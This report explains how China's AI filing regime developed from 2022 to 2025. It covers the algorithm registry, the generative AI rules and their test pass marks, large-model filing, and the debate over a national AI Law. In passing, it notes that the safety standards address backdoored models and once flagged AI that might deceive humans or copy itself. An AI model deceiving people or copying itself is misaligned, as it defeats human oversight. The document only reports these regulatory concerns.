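# How China's AI filing regime and the debate over it changed, 2022–2025

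## What filing means in China, and the algorithm registry of 2022

China regulates public-facing AI mainly by requiring companies to file it with regulators. Since March 2022, companies that run certain algorithms have had to file them in a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Since 2023, the CAC has also run a second, more demanding filing track for generative AI services such as chatbots. The CAC and other agencies wrote the rules for both tracks themselves. China planned a national AI Law in 2023 and 2024, but its legislative plans for 2025 no longer mentioned one, and that year's main new rules covered labels on AI-generated content. The 2022 algorithm registry is the oldest part of this system, and the later parts build on it.

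### Filing, the CAC and the rank of its rules

Filing (*beian*, 备案) means putting something on record with an authority, which looks over the papers and issues a number. Chinese administration has long used it. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) gives construction projects, published books and the color of each car as examples, and describes such systems as records, explicitly not licenses. A noncommercial website, for instance, files, while a commercial one needs a license. A 2018 notice on cutting business permits from the State Council, China's cabinet, *国务院关于在全国推开“证照分离”改革的通知*, likewise lists replacing approval with filing as one way to reduce the burden on companies. So a company that has to "file" has some reason to expect paperwork rather than a decision on whether to approve it.

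The CAC dates from 2014, and its central job has always been online content. It has since added cybersecurity and data policy, through reorganizations and its own efforts to claim more authority. It is a Communist Party office that also has an identity within the government, which Sheehan calls "one organization with two nameplates".

The algorithm rules sit fairly low in China's legal order. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank above State Council regulations, which rank above the departmental rules that ministries and agencies issue. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) places the algorithm rules in this lowest group, though they still bind companies within their field. An agency can make such rules quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of the algorithm rules on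 August 27, 2021, and signed the final version with three other agencies on December 31.

### Why recommendation algorithms came first

Recommendation algorithms decide what each user sees in a feed, a search page or an online shop. They were an odd first target for AI regulation, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the rules. Sheehan traces the choice to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. In December 2016, when Toutiao was the country's most popular news app, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming told the magazine *Caijing* that it needed no editor-in-chief. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In Sheehan's account, the core problem was responsibility, because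 an algorithm was now choosing which stories to feature, and the party had always been able to find the person who made that choice.

The drafters also took up other grievances. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ran a long article on delivery riders who broke traffic laws, and sometimes died, trying to meet the deadlines their apps set. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the outcry led directly to the regulation's article on workers' pay and rest. The market regulator became a co-signatory and was probably the source of the ban on using algorithms for monopolistic ends.

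The origin of the registry itself is less clear. The earliest public call for one that Sheehan found came in 2016 from the legal scholar Liu Deliang, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an ad on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, one expert also pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms, which covers tools used by public agencies and so lets citizens check on their government. The Chinese registry instead covers private companies, and only the state sees most of what they file.

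### The 2022 Provisions, step by step

The Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, which created the registry, took effect on March 1, 2022. DigiChina, a Stanford project, translated them into English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The Provisions cover algorithms that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter searches or dispatch work, and they give users the right to switch recommendations off. Only some of the companies they cover have to file.

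A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Provisions define neither phrase. The closest thing to a definition is in older CAC rules on security assessments, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. Those rules list forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), plus any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to specific activities. Because that last clause more or less restates the test, a social network can be sure it is covered, but a job board or delivery app has to guess or ask the local CAC office.

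The clock starts when the service does. Within ten working days of starting to provide it, the company must submit, through the CAC's online system:

- its name, the form of the service and the field of application
- the type of algorithm
- a security self-assessment, which is the company's own report on risks and safeguards
- the text that it proposes to make public

The CAC or its provincial office then has thirty working days to decide. If the papers are complete, it grants the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. Otherwise it refuses and must explain why. The company must show the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public entry. It has ten working days to update the filing when any of the information changes, and twenty working days to cancel it after closing the service.

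No step in this sequence amounts to official permission. A service could lawfully run for up to forty working days, or about two months, before the company received a filing number, and the only ground for refusal in the text is missing documents. The Provisions separately require a security assessment under "relevant State regulations", most plausibly the 2018 rules, under which a company must submit its assessment report before a new service goes online. The company does the assessment itself, however, or hires someone to do it. Officials review the report and can order a new one, but the 2018 rules include no step for approving a launch. Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as "pre-market approval", which fits what filing became after generative AI services entered it in 2023 much better than it fits the 2022 text.

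The penalties were also mild. A company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000). A company that files false material loses its filing and, in serious cases, faces a fine in the same range. Only the suspension would do much harm to a company as large as Alibaba.

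In practice the paperwork is somewhat heavier than the Provisions suggest. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a later guide for local companies, adds a letter of commitment and a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. A company files its own details first, and can file an algorithm only after officials have cleared those details.

### The first thirty algorithms

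The CAC published its first list of filed algorithms on August 12, 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*. The law firm Linklaters counted 30 algorithms from 24 companies, in use across 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-programs. The list covered most of the large consumer platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan. Seventeen of the 30 entries were for personalized recommendation.

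Linklaters had expected the test, as worded, to catch mostly news and other content services. But the first batch also included algorithms that match riders to food orders, recommend jobs and turn voice messages into text. Linklaters could not tell whether companies were eager to look compliant or provincial CAC offices were reading the undefined test broadly. Companies also had more to file because each algorithm needs its own entry. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reports that some had to make more than five filings for a single app.

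The public learned very little from these filings. For example, the "hot search" list on Weibo, China's main microblogging platform, bears directly on public opinion because it ranks the topics people are talking about. Its entry, number 7 in the CAC's list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), contains only the algorithm's name, its category (ranking and selection), the company, the products that use it, a filing number and a sentence on its purpose, which is to rank hot content using data on what users search for, discuss and spread.

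A separate public page on the registry's website goes one step further and describes how the algorithm works. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote the description, which comes down to a formula:

hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

They remark that someone who knew nothing about Weibo could more or less have guessed the formula. It doesn't help a reader understand why a topic rose or vanished, because it doesn't specify how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, or what goes into the coefficient. It also has no term for human intervention, although the Provisions require platforms to have a mechanism for it and to give prominence to "mainstream" content in hot-search lists.

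Some disclosures are a little more detailed. Youku's *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, the video platform's description of its filed algorithms, lists the techniques behind its search function, including text matching through an inverted index (a table that links each word to the videos containing it) and neural-network matching. But this is textbook material too, and nobody could use it to check how Youku treats a particular video.

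### What the regulator receives

The CAC collects much more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du learned this from a user manual that anyone could download from the registry's website, with screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. One form has fields for the name and source of each data set behind the algorithm, whether open-source or built by the company, and a question on whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another page, the company uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF.

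Outsiders have not seen these self-assessments. Sheehan thinks they are probably modeled on the 2018 rules, and if so, they deal more with control of the service than with the mathematics of the algorithm. Those rules require a company to report on its security staff, checks on users' real identities, logs of what users post, measures against unlawful content, and arrangements for helping the police and the CAC.

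Sheehan and Du treat the section on training data as a requirement, but Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter piece that went through the same manual field by field in August 2022, reports that companies could leave the whole section blank. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC had included a place for the names of data sets but did not yet require them, and the self-assessment was the more important part of the filing.

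### Source code, trade secrets and expertise

Much of the foreign coverage in August 2022 was about corporate secrets. *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), a Bloomberg story carried by Caixin Global, warned that the filing could compromise closely guarded corporate information, and noted that outsiders did not know how much software the companies had shown officials in private. In the BBC's *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*, Liang (2022) pointed out that Meta and Alphabet had successfully argued in the United States that their algorithms were trade secrets. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told McGregor (2022), in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, that the CAC's eventual access to code was "a big question mark".

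The manual did not confirm the fear. None of the forms it shows has a field for source code, and Sheehan and Du conclude that filing did not give the government direct access to the algorithms. This isn't quite proof, since the manual doesn't show the forms for two other sections, on the algorithm's "strategy" and on risk prevention. Officials could also get at the code another way, because the Provisions let the CAC and other agencies carry out their own security assessments and require companies to give them the technical and data support they need. Officials must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential. A company worried about its code probably had more to fear from these assessments than from the registry.

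The opposite criticism was that officials would not understand what they received. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on a meeting between the CAC and ByteDance, where the officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details" and the company's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du add that even the developers of a deep-learning system often cannot explain why it produces a particular recommendation. Even an expert regulator with a complete filing might therefore be unable to predict how the algorithm will behave.

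Sheehan and Du accept most of this but still think the registry was worth building from the regulator's point of view. Before it, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a thin record shows them which algorithms matter and where they lack information, and it provides "scaffolding" for later demands. They compare it with China's first attempts to control the internet and social media. Observers often called those attempts futile, but officials kept tightening them until they had the control they wanted.

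This reply's forecast has proved fairly accurate. Later rules on synthetic content and generative AI also required companies to file with the same registry, and Pi and colleagues found that the CAC had begun using separate self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm, each with its own list of risks. The doubt about expertise is harder to resolve, because longer forms also take more skill to check. In 2026, Pi and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether the authorities could fully verify what companies submit.

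## How the 2023 rules turned filing into a check before release

### Deep synthesis

The first rules to extend the registry beyond recommendation algorithms took effect on January 10, 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Sheehan reports that Tencent popularized the term as a milder substitute for "deepfakes". Faked faces and voices were the main worry, but the definition also includes question-and-answer dialogue, according to the English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. So the rules already covered chatbots when the CAC and two ministries finished them on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

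A deep synthesis provider has to file with the existing registry if its service meets the 2022 test on public opinion and social mobilization. "Technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, now have to file too. AGORA's translation is muddled on this point, but the one in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, makes clear that suppliers follow the same procedure as providers. If a video app licenses a face-swapping engine, the makers of both the app and the engine have to file. The registry has since gained a separate self-assessment template for each role. In the comparison by Pi and colleagues, only the provider's template covers governance of the "content ecosystem", presumably because the supplier doesn't run the platform.

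The rules also require app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove the service if it breaks the rules.

Providers must add an unobtrusive technical mark to everything their users generate or edit. They must also add a conspicuous label to content that might confuse or mislead the public. The listed cases include chat and writing that imitate a person, synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic immersive scenes. Nobody may delete or hide the labels.

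### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10 (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*). The final Interim Measures are dated July 10 and took effect on August 15. The table compares the draft in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

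| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase them |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the mainland public |
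| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before they start | Only services that meet the 2022 test, with no stated timing |
| Unlawful output | Retrain or otherwise adjust the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' identities | Providers must require real names | Providers sign service agreements with registered users |
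| Penalties where higher laws set none | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fine |

The draft's requirement that output and training data be true was the hardest to meet, and Sheehan called it "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. A developer can make a language model wrong less often, but can't guarantee that it will never produce a false sentence. No one can check every line of a training set that includes much of the internet, either. The final rules require developers to take steps to improve accuracy instead of guaranteeing it.

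The change in scope between the draft and the final text may have been smaller than it looks. Zou and Zhang read the draft as reaching beyond services for the public, and DigiChina's translation also has it covering "research, development, and use". But the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products in order to serve the public. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* read it that way and objected that the draft left "the public" ambiguous. The final text excluded laboratories and companies that use a model only in-house.

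The change in timing matters most for filing. The April draft required a security assessment and a filing "before" a company served the public. The final text, issued in July, dropped "before" and requires companies to carry out an assessment under "relevant state provisions". Those provisions probably include the 2018 rules, which require the assessment report before launch, so some of the original timing survives. The final text was still looser on filing than the draft, but filing soon became much stricter in practice.

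The CAC had issued the draft alone. Six other agencies signed the final version with it, including the ministries of education and of science and technology, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planner, was listed directly after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment treats this as a sign of the commission's rising influence, since the order of signatures on a major Chinese regulation partly reflects an agency's rank.

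### Who pressed for the changes

Chinese legal scholars and researchers led much of the public effort to change the draft rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they held roundtables and published articles with specific suggestions, many of which were included in the final text. They based their argument on the state's own concern with security. Wang Liming, a prominent law professor whom Zou and Zhang cite, argued that the most significant danger for China was falling behind technologically. Another scholar, Zhang Linghan, used a phrase common in party circles in the title of an analysis: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

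Companies wanted similar changes but asked for them privately. Baidu had the most obvious stake, because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, by invitation only a month before the draft came out. It is hard to say how much its lobbying achieved, partly because it was private and partly because officials had their own reasons to favor the changes. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and in October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. China's economy had grown only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023.

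The final text reflects this shift in priorities by giving "development" and "security" equal weight and citing the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress among its legal bases. But the companies didn't get everything they wanted, because providers are still responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate, and the more prominent ones still have to file.

### A second track beside the registry

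Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and filing with the 2022 registry. The filing was nothing new for these companies, but the security assessment seems to be where the second track came from. It grew into a separate review, often called large-model filing, although the Interim Measures never mention a second filing. Pi and colleagues describe the result as a "de facto" dual system. In their account, the registry covers what a service does to its users, while large-model filing examines the model itself, including its training data and safeguards. A company with its own model and a public chatbot generally goes through both.

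TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out detailed criteria later, circulating a draft in October 2023 and releasing the finished technical document on February 29, 2024. The Carnegie Endowment counted 64 generative AI services that companies filed in 2023, so the earliest ones went through before the criteria were final.

The document is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

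- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- two kinds of unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical information

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and several start-ups helped draft the document, so some of the companies that had to pass the tests also helped write them. Zhang Linghan is also listed as a main drafter.

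### One company's filing, step by step

Suppose that in 2024 Heron, an invented company in Hangzhou, has trained a language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. It files the algorithm through the registry's website, much as it would for a recommendation feed. It also has to deal with the provincial CAC office in person about the model.

Heron's self-assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, Heron assesses the material there, and it can't use the source if more than 5 percent contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. It checks again after collection. It also needs license agreements for open-source data, contracts for data it buys and records of permission for anything its users typed in.

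Next, Heron prepares a keyword list for filtering and a bank of test questions. The list needs at least 10,000 terms, and Heron should update it weekly. The bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Heron also writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set has to include questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail.

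Heron then draws random samples and applies these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by staff | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods: staff, keywords and classification models | 90% free of the listed risks |
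| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 percent mark is fairly lenient, since a model could pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contained one of the listed risks. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this may be because a chatbot's bad answer reaches a single user, while a social media post can spread to millions.

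Heron can do the assessment itself or hire someone. If it does the work in-house, the report needs signatures from Heron's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. If Heron misses a pass mark, it can report that it meets the requirements only partially, and explain what it has done and how it plans to meet the rest. Officials then decide whether that is good enough.

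Heron submits the report along with its service agreement, data annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. Pi and colleagues describe the next stage as a series of consultations, tests and evaluations with the local office. Heron may have to change the model or the paperwork and come back. Once the provincial office is satisfied, the file goes to the national CAC for further review. If it passes that review too, Heron receives a filing number, which it displays with its service.

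### What the 2025 standard changed

A national standard that builds on the 2024 document took effect on November 1, 2025 (English version in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). It keeps the main pass marks but moves most of them to an appendix "for reference", leaving only the 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent mark for answers in the main text. Its number also begins with GB/T, the prefix for recommended rather than mandatory standards. Companies probably have less freedom than this suggests, since Pi and colleagues call the standard a de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

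Some of the tests became broader. Staff now check 4,000 items for each type of training data, such as text or images, where the older document asked for 4,000 in total. The question banks must cover every language and type of content that the service supports. New rules cover backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and models that run on a user's own device, which need a built-in filter and safety logs. The appendix also gives assessors more detailed audit instructions, such as which records to sample and which employees to interview.

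The 2025 standard dropped other requirements from the 2024 document, including the three signatures and a check on whether the supply of chips and software was secure. It also dropped an instruction for companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of generative AI to create malware or biological weapons. That instruction had no test attached to it.

The new standard also leaves out a rule that anyone building on another company's foundation model must choose one with a filing. The underlying model's filing still matters, because a separate procedure for apps depends on it.

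### Apps on a filed model

If a travel company connected its app to Heron's filed model to help customers plan trips, it would register (*dengji*, 登记) with the local CAC office instead of completing a full filing, because it hasn't trained a model. There would be no national review. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a streamlined process, mainly for record-keeping and supervision, without substantive approval beforehand.

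This saves officials from testing the same model again for each app. It also makes a filing worth more to Heron, whose customers can take the shorter route. But the travel company adds its own instructions and documents to the model, so its assistant may give answers that Heron's tests never covered. The travel company is still a provider under the Interim Measures and is responsible for those answers, though officials have looked at them much less closely.

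### Is large-model filing a license?

A license is normally permission that an authority must give before an activity starts, after judging whether the applicant meets certain conditions. Pi and colleagues call the whole Chinese system "pre-market approval" and consider it illegal to launch a service without a filing number. In practice, large-model filing mostly fits their description. Officials examine how the model behaves as well as whether the paperwork is complete, and a company that fails may be unable to launch. Some app stores have removed apps that didn't comply and now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list new apps.

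The legal text gives less support to the view that filing is a license. The Interim Measures don't make a filing number a condition for opening a service. A separate article refers to administrative permits required by laws and administrative regulations. Both rank above the Interim Measures, so the drafters don't seem to have thought they were creating a permit of their own. Pi and colleagues themselves find no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing. Large-model filing therefore seems to work as a license without the legal form of one.

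Unlike the 2022 Provisions, the Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision and list no grounds for rejecting a model. If the provincial office keeps asking for changes, a company like Heron has no clear rule to invoke.

There is still a reasonable case for checking models before release. Officials can find a serious fault before it reaches the public, and problems in training data are easier to fix before a model is finished. Because the pass marks are public, a company can also test its model against them before it applies. The Carnegie Endowment judges the standards "highly burdensome" but thinks they gave developers a clearer path to compliance. Some requirements, such as the rules on consent for personal data, protect users and have little to do with censorship.

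A large company like Baidu can easily pay people to read thousands of samples and update a keyword list every week, but a small start-up may struggle to. Local governments offset some of the cost, and Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Money doesn't shorten the delays, though, and these are a particular problem because developers replace their models so often. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are enforceable for much the same reason. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update, so the version that officials tested may not be the one people are using a few months later.

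Critics can also point out that the tests' keyword list and the questions a model should refuse need to cover only the first two groups of risks, socialist core values and discrimination. The first group does include violence and terrorism, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that specialized CAC teams concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions. This suggests that political control is the main priority in practice.

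The results also may not prove much. Heron writes its own test questions, and a 90 percent pass rate on easy questions shows much less than the same rate on questions written to make the model fail. Officials can compensate by testing the model themselves if they have good questions and enough skilled staff. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials do this.

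## The national AI Law: listed in 2023 and 2024, no longer named in 2025

A national law could settle questions that the CAC's rules leave open, such as whether a company needs official permission to launch a chatbot and how long officials can take to decide. The government put an AI law on its agenda in June 2023, while the CAC was still revising its generative AI rules, but more than three years later China still has no such law.

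### How a bill moves up the plans

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws, each publish a legislative plan every year. The State Council's plan covers the bills its ministries are drafting for the legislature, and the Standing Committee's plan covers the bills it will review.

A subject may start as a research topic, with no named bill. It can then become a preparatory item, a named bill that ministries are working on with no commitment to submit it that year. The top tier is bills for submission, called bills for review in the Standing Committee's plan. The State Council's 2025 plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), lists 16 bills for submission, each with the ministry responsible for drafting it, and 25 preparatory items with no ministry named.

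NPC Observer (2024), a site that follows the legislature, calls preparatory items "backup projects". It expects most to become law eventually, but not to be reviewed in the year of the plan. Some move quickly. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) listed a law on activities in Antarctica as a preparatory item, and the committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) listed it among the bills already under review. A telecommunications law was preparatory in both years.

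The State Council's and the Standing Committee's plans don't always agree. In 2025, the State Council planned to submit a medical security law within the year, while the Standing Committee still listed it as preparatory. This matters for AI because people who read only one of the plans reached different conclusions from people who read both.

### What each plan provided

The AI Law first appeared in the State Council's plan of June 6, 2023, which Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* summarizes. It appeared again in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The table gives the wording in English, and includes the Chinese where the original wording matters.

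| Plan | Wording on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law (人工智能法草案) to the Standing Committee | Preparatory item |
| State Council, 2024 | The same draft law, again for preparation | Preparatory item |
| NPC Standing Committee, 2024 | Research legislation on several subjects, including the "healthy development" of AI | Research topic |
| State Council, 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) | No named bill |
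| NPC Standing Committee, 2025 | Speed up research and drafting on the healthy development of AI and other subjects, with review as circumstances permit | Unnamed project under the preparatory heading |

The government planned to submit 21 bills in 2024, according to the State Council's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), and the AI Law was not among them. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) said that the State Council would submit the draft law for review that year, but this appears to overlook the word "prepare" in the legislative plan.

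In 2025 the named draft disappeared from the State Council's plan. All that remained was a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, and the list of bills attached to the plan left AI out altogether. (The State Council marked the published text as abridged, so there is a small chance that the full version had more.)

Observers disagreed about what this meant. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), which came out the day after the plan, reported that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That October, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described a "strategic shift away" from a single comprehensive law, and called that law stalled. Anyone who compared only the State Council's plans for 2024 and 2025 would have seen a named bill vanish, and could easily have concluded that the government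 had scrapped it. In the Standing Committee's plans, AI at least kept its place, and it may have moved up slightly, since the 2025 wording covers drafting as well as research. (The 2024 wording comes from NPC Observer's English summary, so the step up could be smaller than it looks.)

Under the 2023 and 2024 plans, the government was to work on one particular law, the AI Law. The 2025 plan no longer named it, and the government could satisfy the new wording by amending existing laws or passing several narrow ones, so it was no longer clear that there would be a single law. "Scrapped" still seems too strong, because the State Council had never submitted a bill that it could withdraw, and work on AI legislation was supposed to continue. But "did not advance" is a little generous, because the law had lost its place in the plan.

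### What the law might have done to filing

The government has never published a draft of its own, but two groups of scholars with some standing among officials published theirs in the spring of 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), is usually called the scholars' draft. Its lead drafter, Zhang Linghan, also helped write the test criteria for large-model filing. The other text, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), came from a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The group included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

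Neither draft reliably shows what the government would have proposed. The editor Graham Webster, introducing the first version of the Model Law to English readers in DigiChina's *Forum*, called its connection to any eventual law uncertain. But the drafts are the best evidence of how a law might have changed filing, and they would have changed it a lot.

Zhou Hui explained the Model Law's approach in May 2024 in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a journal roundtable with Zhang Linghan and other drafters. The law would set a "negative list" of risky activities, and a company would need a license before developing or providing anything on it. Services off the list would only have to file once they had a certain number of users, and officials would supervise them afterward. Companies that only do research wouldn't have to file. English summaries often call the filing procedure registration, but Zhou Hui's word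 is *beian*, the same filing that companies do now.

The scholars' draft instead singles out "critical AI". This covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use.

| | Model Law 2.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| License needed | For activities on the negative list | Only where a law or State Council regulation requires one |
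| Filing needed | For services off the list with enough users | For critical AI, after regulators designate it |
| No filing | Pure research and smaller services | Other AI, unless other laws or regulations require it |
| Regulator | One main AI authority | Existing departments, with a body to coordinate them |
| Free open-source AI | Reduced liability under some conditions | Exempt from the law |

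Under the Model Law, Heron, the invented chatbot company, could launch first and file once it had enough users, provided chatbots were not on the negative list. Under the scholars' draft, it would do its own risk assessment before launch and keep the report for at least three years. If regulators then designated its model as critical, Heron would have seven working days to file, and officials would have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. Official testing would come later, through regular assessments and random inspections. Neither draft uses the undefined test of public opinion and social mobilization to decide who files.

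Either draft would probably have meant less work for most small companies. For developers of large models, the effect would have depended on details left open in the drafts. If the negative list had been short, most chatbots would have escaped review before launch. If it had included every large foundation model, the existing large-model filing would have become a license in law as well as in practice, and companies would have gained little except clarity.

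The scholars' draft also has much harsher penalties. A company that fails to file an algorithm now faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. Under the draft, a serious violation could cost 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. A company with an effective compliance system could have its penalty reduced or waived.

After the 2024 plan, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept a form of licensing, which it described as "risk-calibrated".

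### The case for waiting

On July 11, 2024, at an internet law conference in Beijing, Wang Hongyu gave the fullest official argument for going slowly. Wang headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which works on legislation for the Standing Committee. Geopolitechs, whose author recorded the speech, notes that an official in that position needs the commission's approval to speak at such an event, so Wang was in effect speaking for it.

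Wang accepted that AI brings risks, including to privacy, security and intellectual property, but he thought it was a mistake to exaggerate them at an early stage. He said that too much concern for safety could hold the technology back and cause China to lose its competitive position, and that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 as a warning. It required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle and is often blamed for the slow start of the British car industry.

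He wanted lawmakers to use existing law as fully as possible before writing a new one. Courts and officials could interpret current rules to decide, for example, when developers may train models on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars. If a problem was urgent, the legislature could amend an existing law or pass a "small, fast, and nimble" new one (小快灵). A general AI law would then deal only with basic questions common to the whole field. Geopolitechs concluded that China wouldn't enact one for at least two or three years, and so far it hasn't.

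Wang gave this speech about six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. DeepSeek's success may have made officials more confident in going slowly, but it can't be the source of the idea.

There is some evidence that the approach works. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied self-driving cars and AI in finance, and found that regulators in both fields moved from local experiments to national standards. A mistake in one city's rules does less damage than one in a national law and is easier to fix. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the magazine Liaowang, makes a similar case for local AI laws as trial runs for national ones.

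Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, added in *Legal Daily*'s *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi would wait to pass a law until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. But AI changes so quickly that lawmakers might never feel ready.

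The argument for experimenting first is also weaker for filing than for self-driving cars. Filing has been a national system since March 2022, so officials had more than two years of experience with it by the time Wang spoke. Zhi himself favors eventually moving the provisions on algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority.

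### The case for a law

Supporters of a law stressed the low rank of the existing rules. In the 2024 roundtable, Zhou Hui argued that this low rank limits what the rules can cover and what regulators can do to enforce them. He also wanted a single main authority, so that several agencies would not regulate the same thing. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, likewise complained that it was unclear who the regulators were and that regulatory methods were inflexible.

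Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had heard more practical complaints. Companies told researchers that they had trouble seeing where the assessment of a large model ended and the separate ethics review began. Small companies often knew little about the rules, and Cheng warned that treating all companies alike could favor large ones. She proposed a simpler filing procedure for small companies, with fewer items to register.

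A law could also limit the CAC's discretion. If the legislature set the deadline and the grounds for refusal that the Interim Measures lack, the CAC couldn't change them on its own. The scholars' draft does a little of this by setting a deadline of 30 working days and leaving licenses to laws and State Council regulations.

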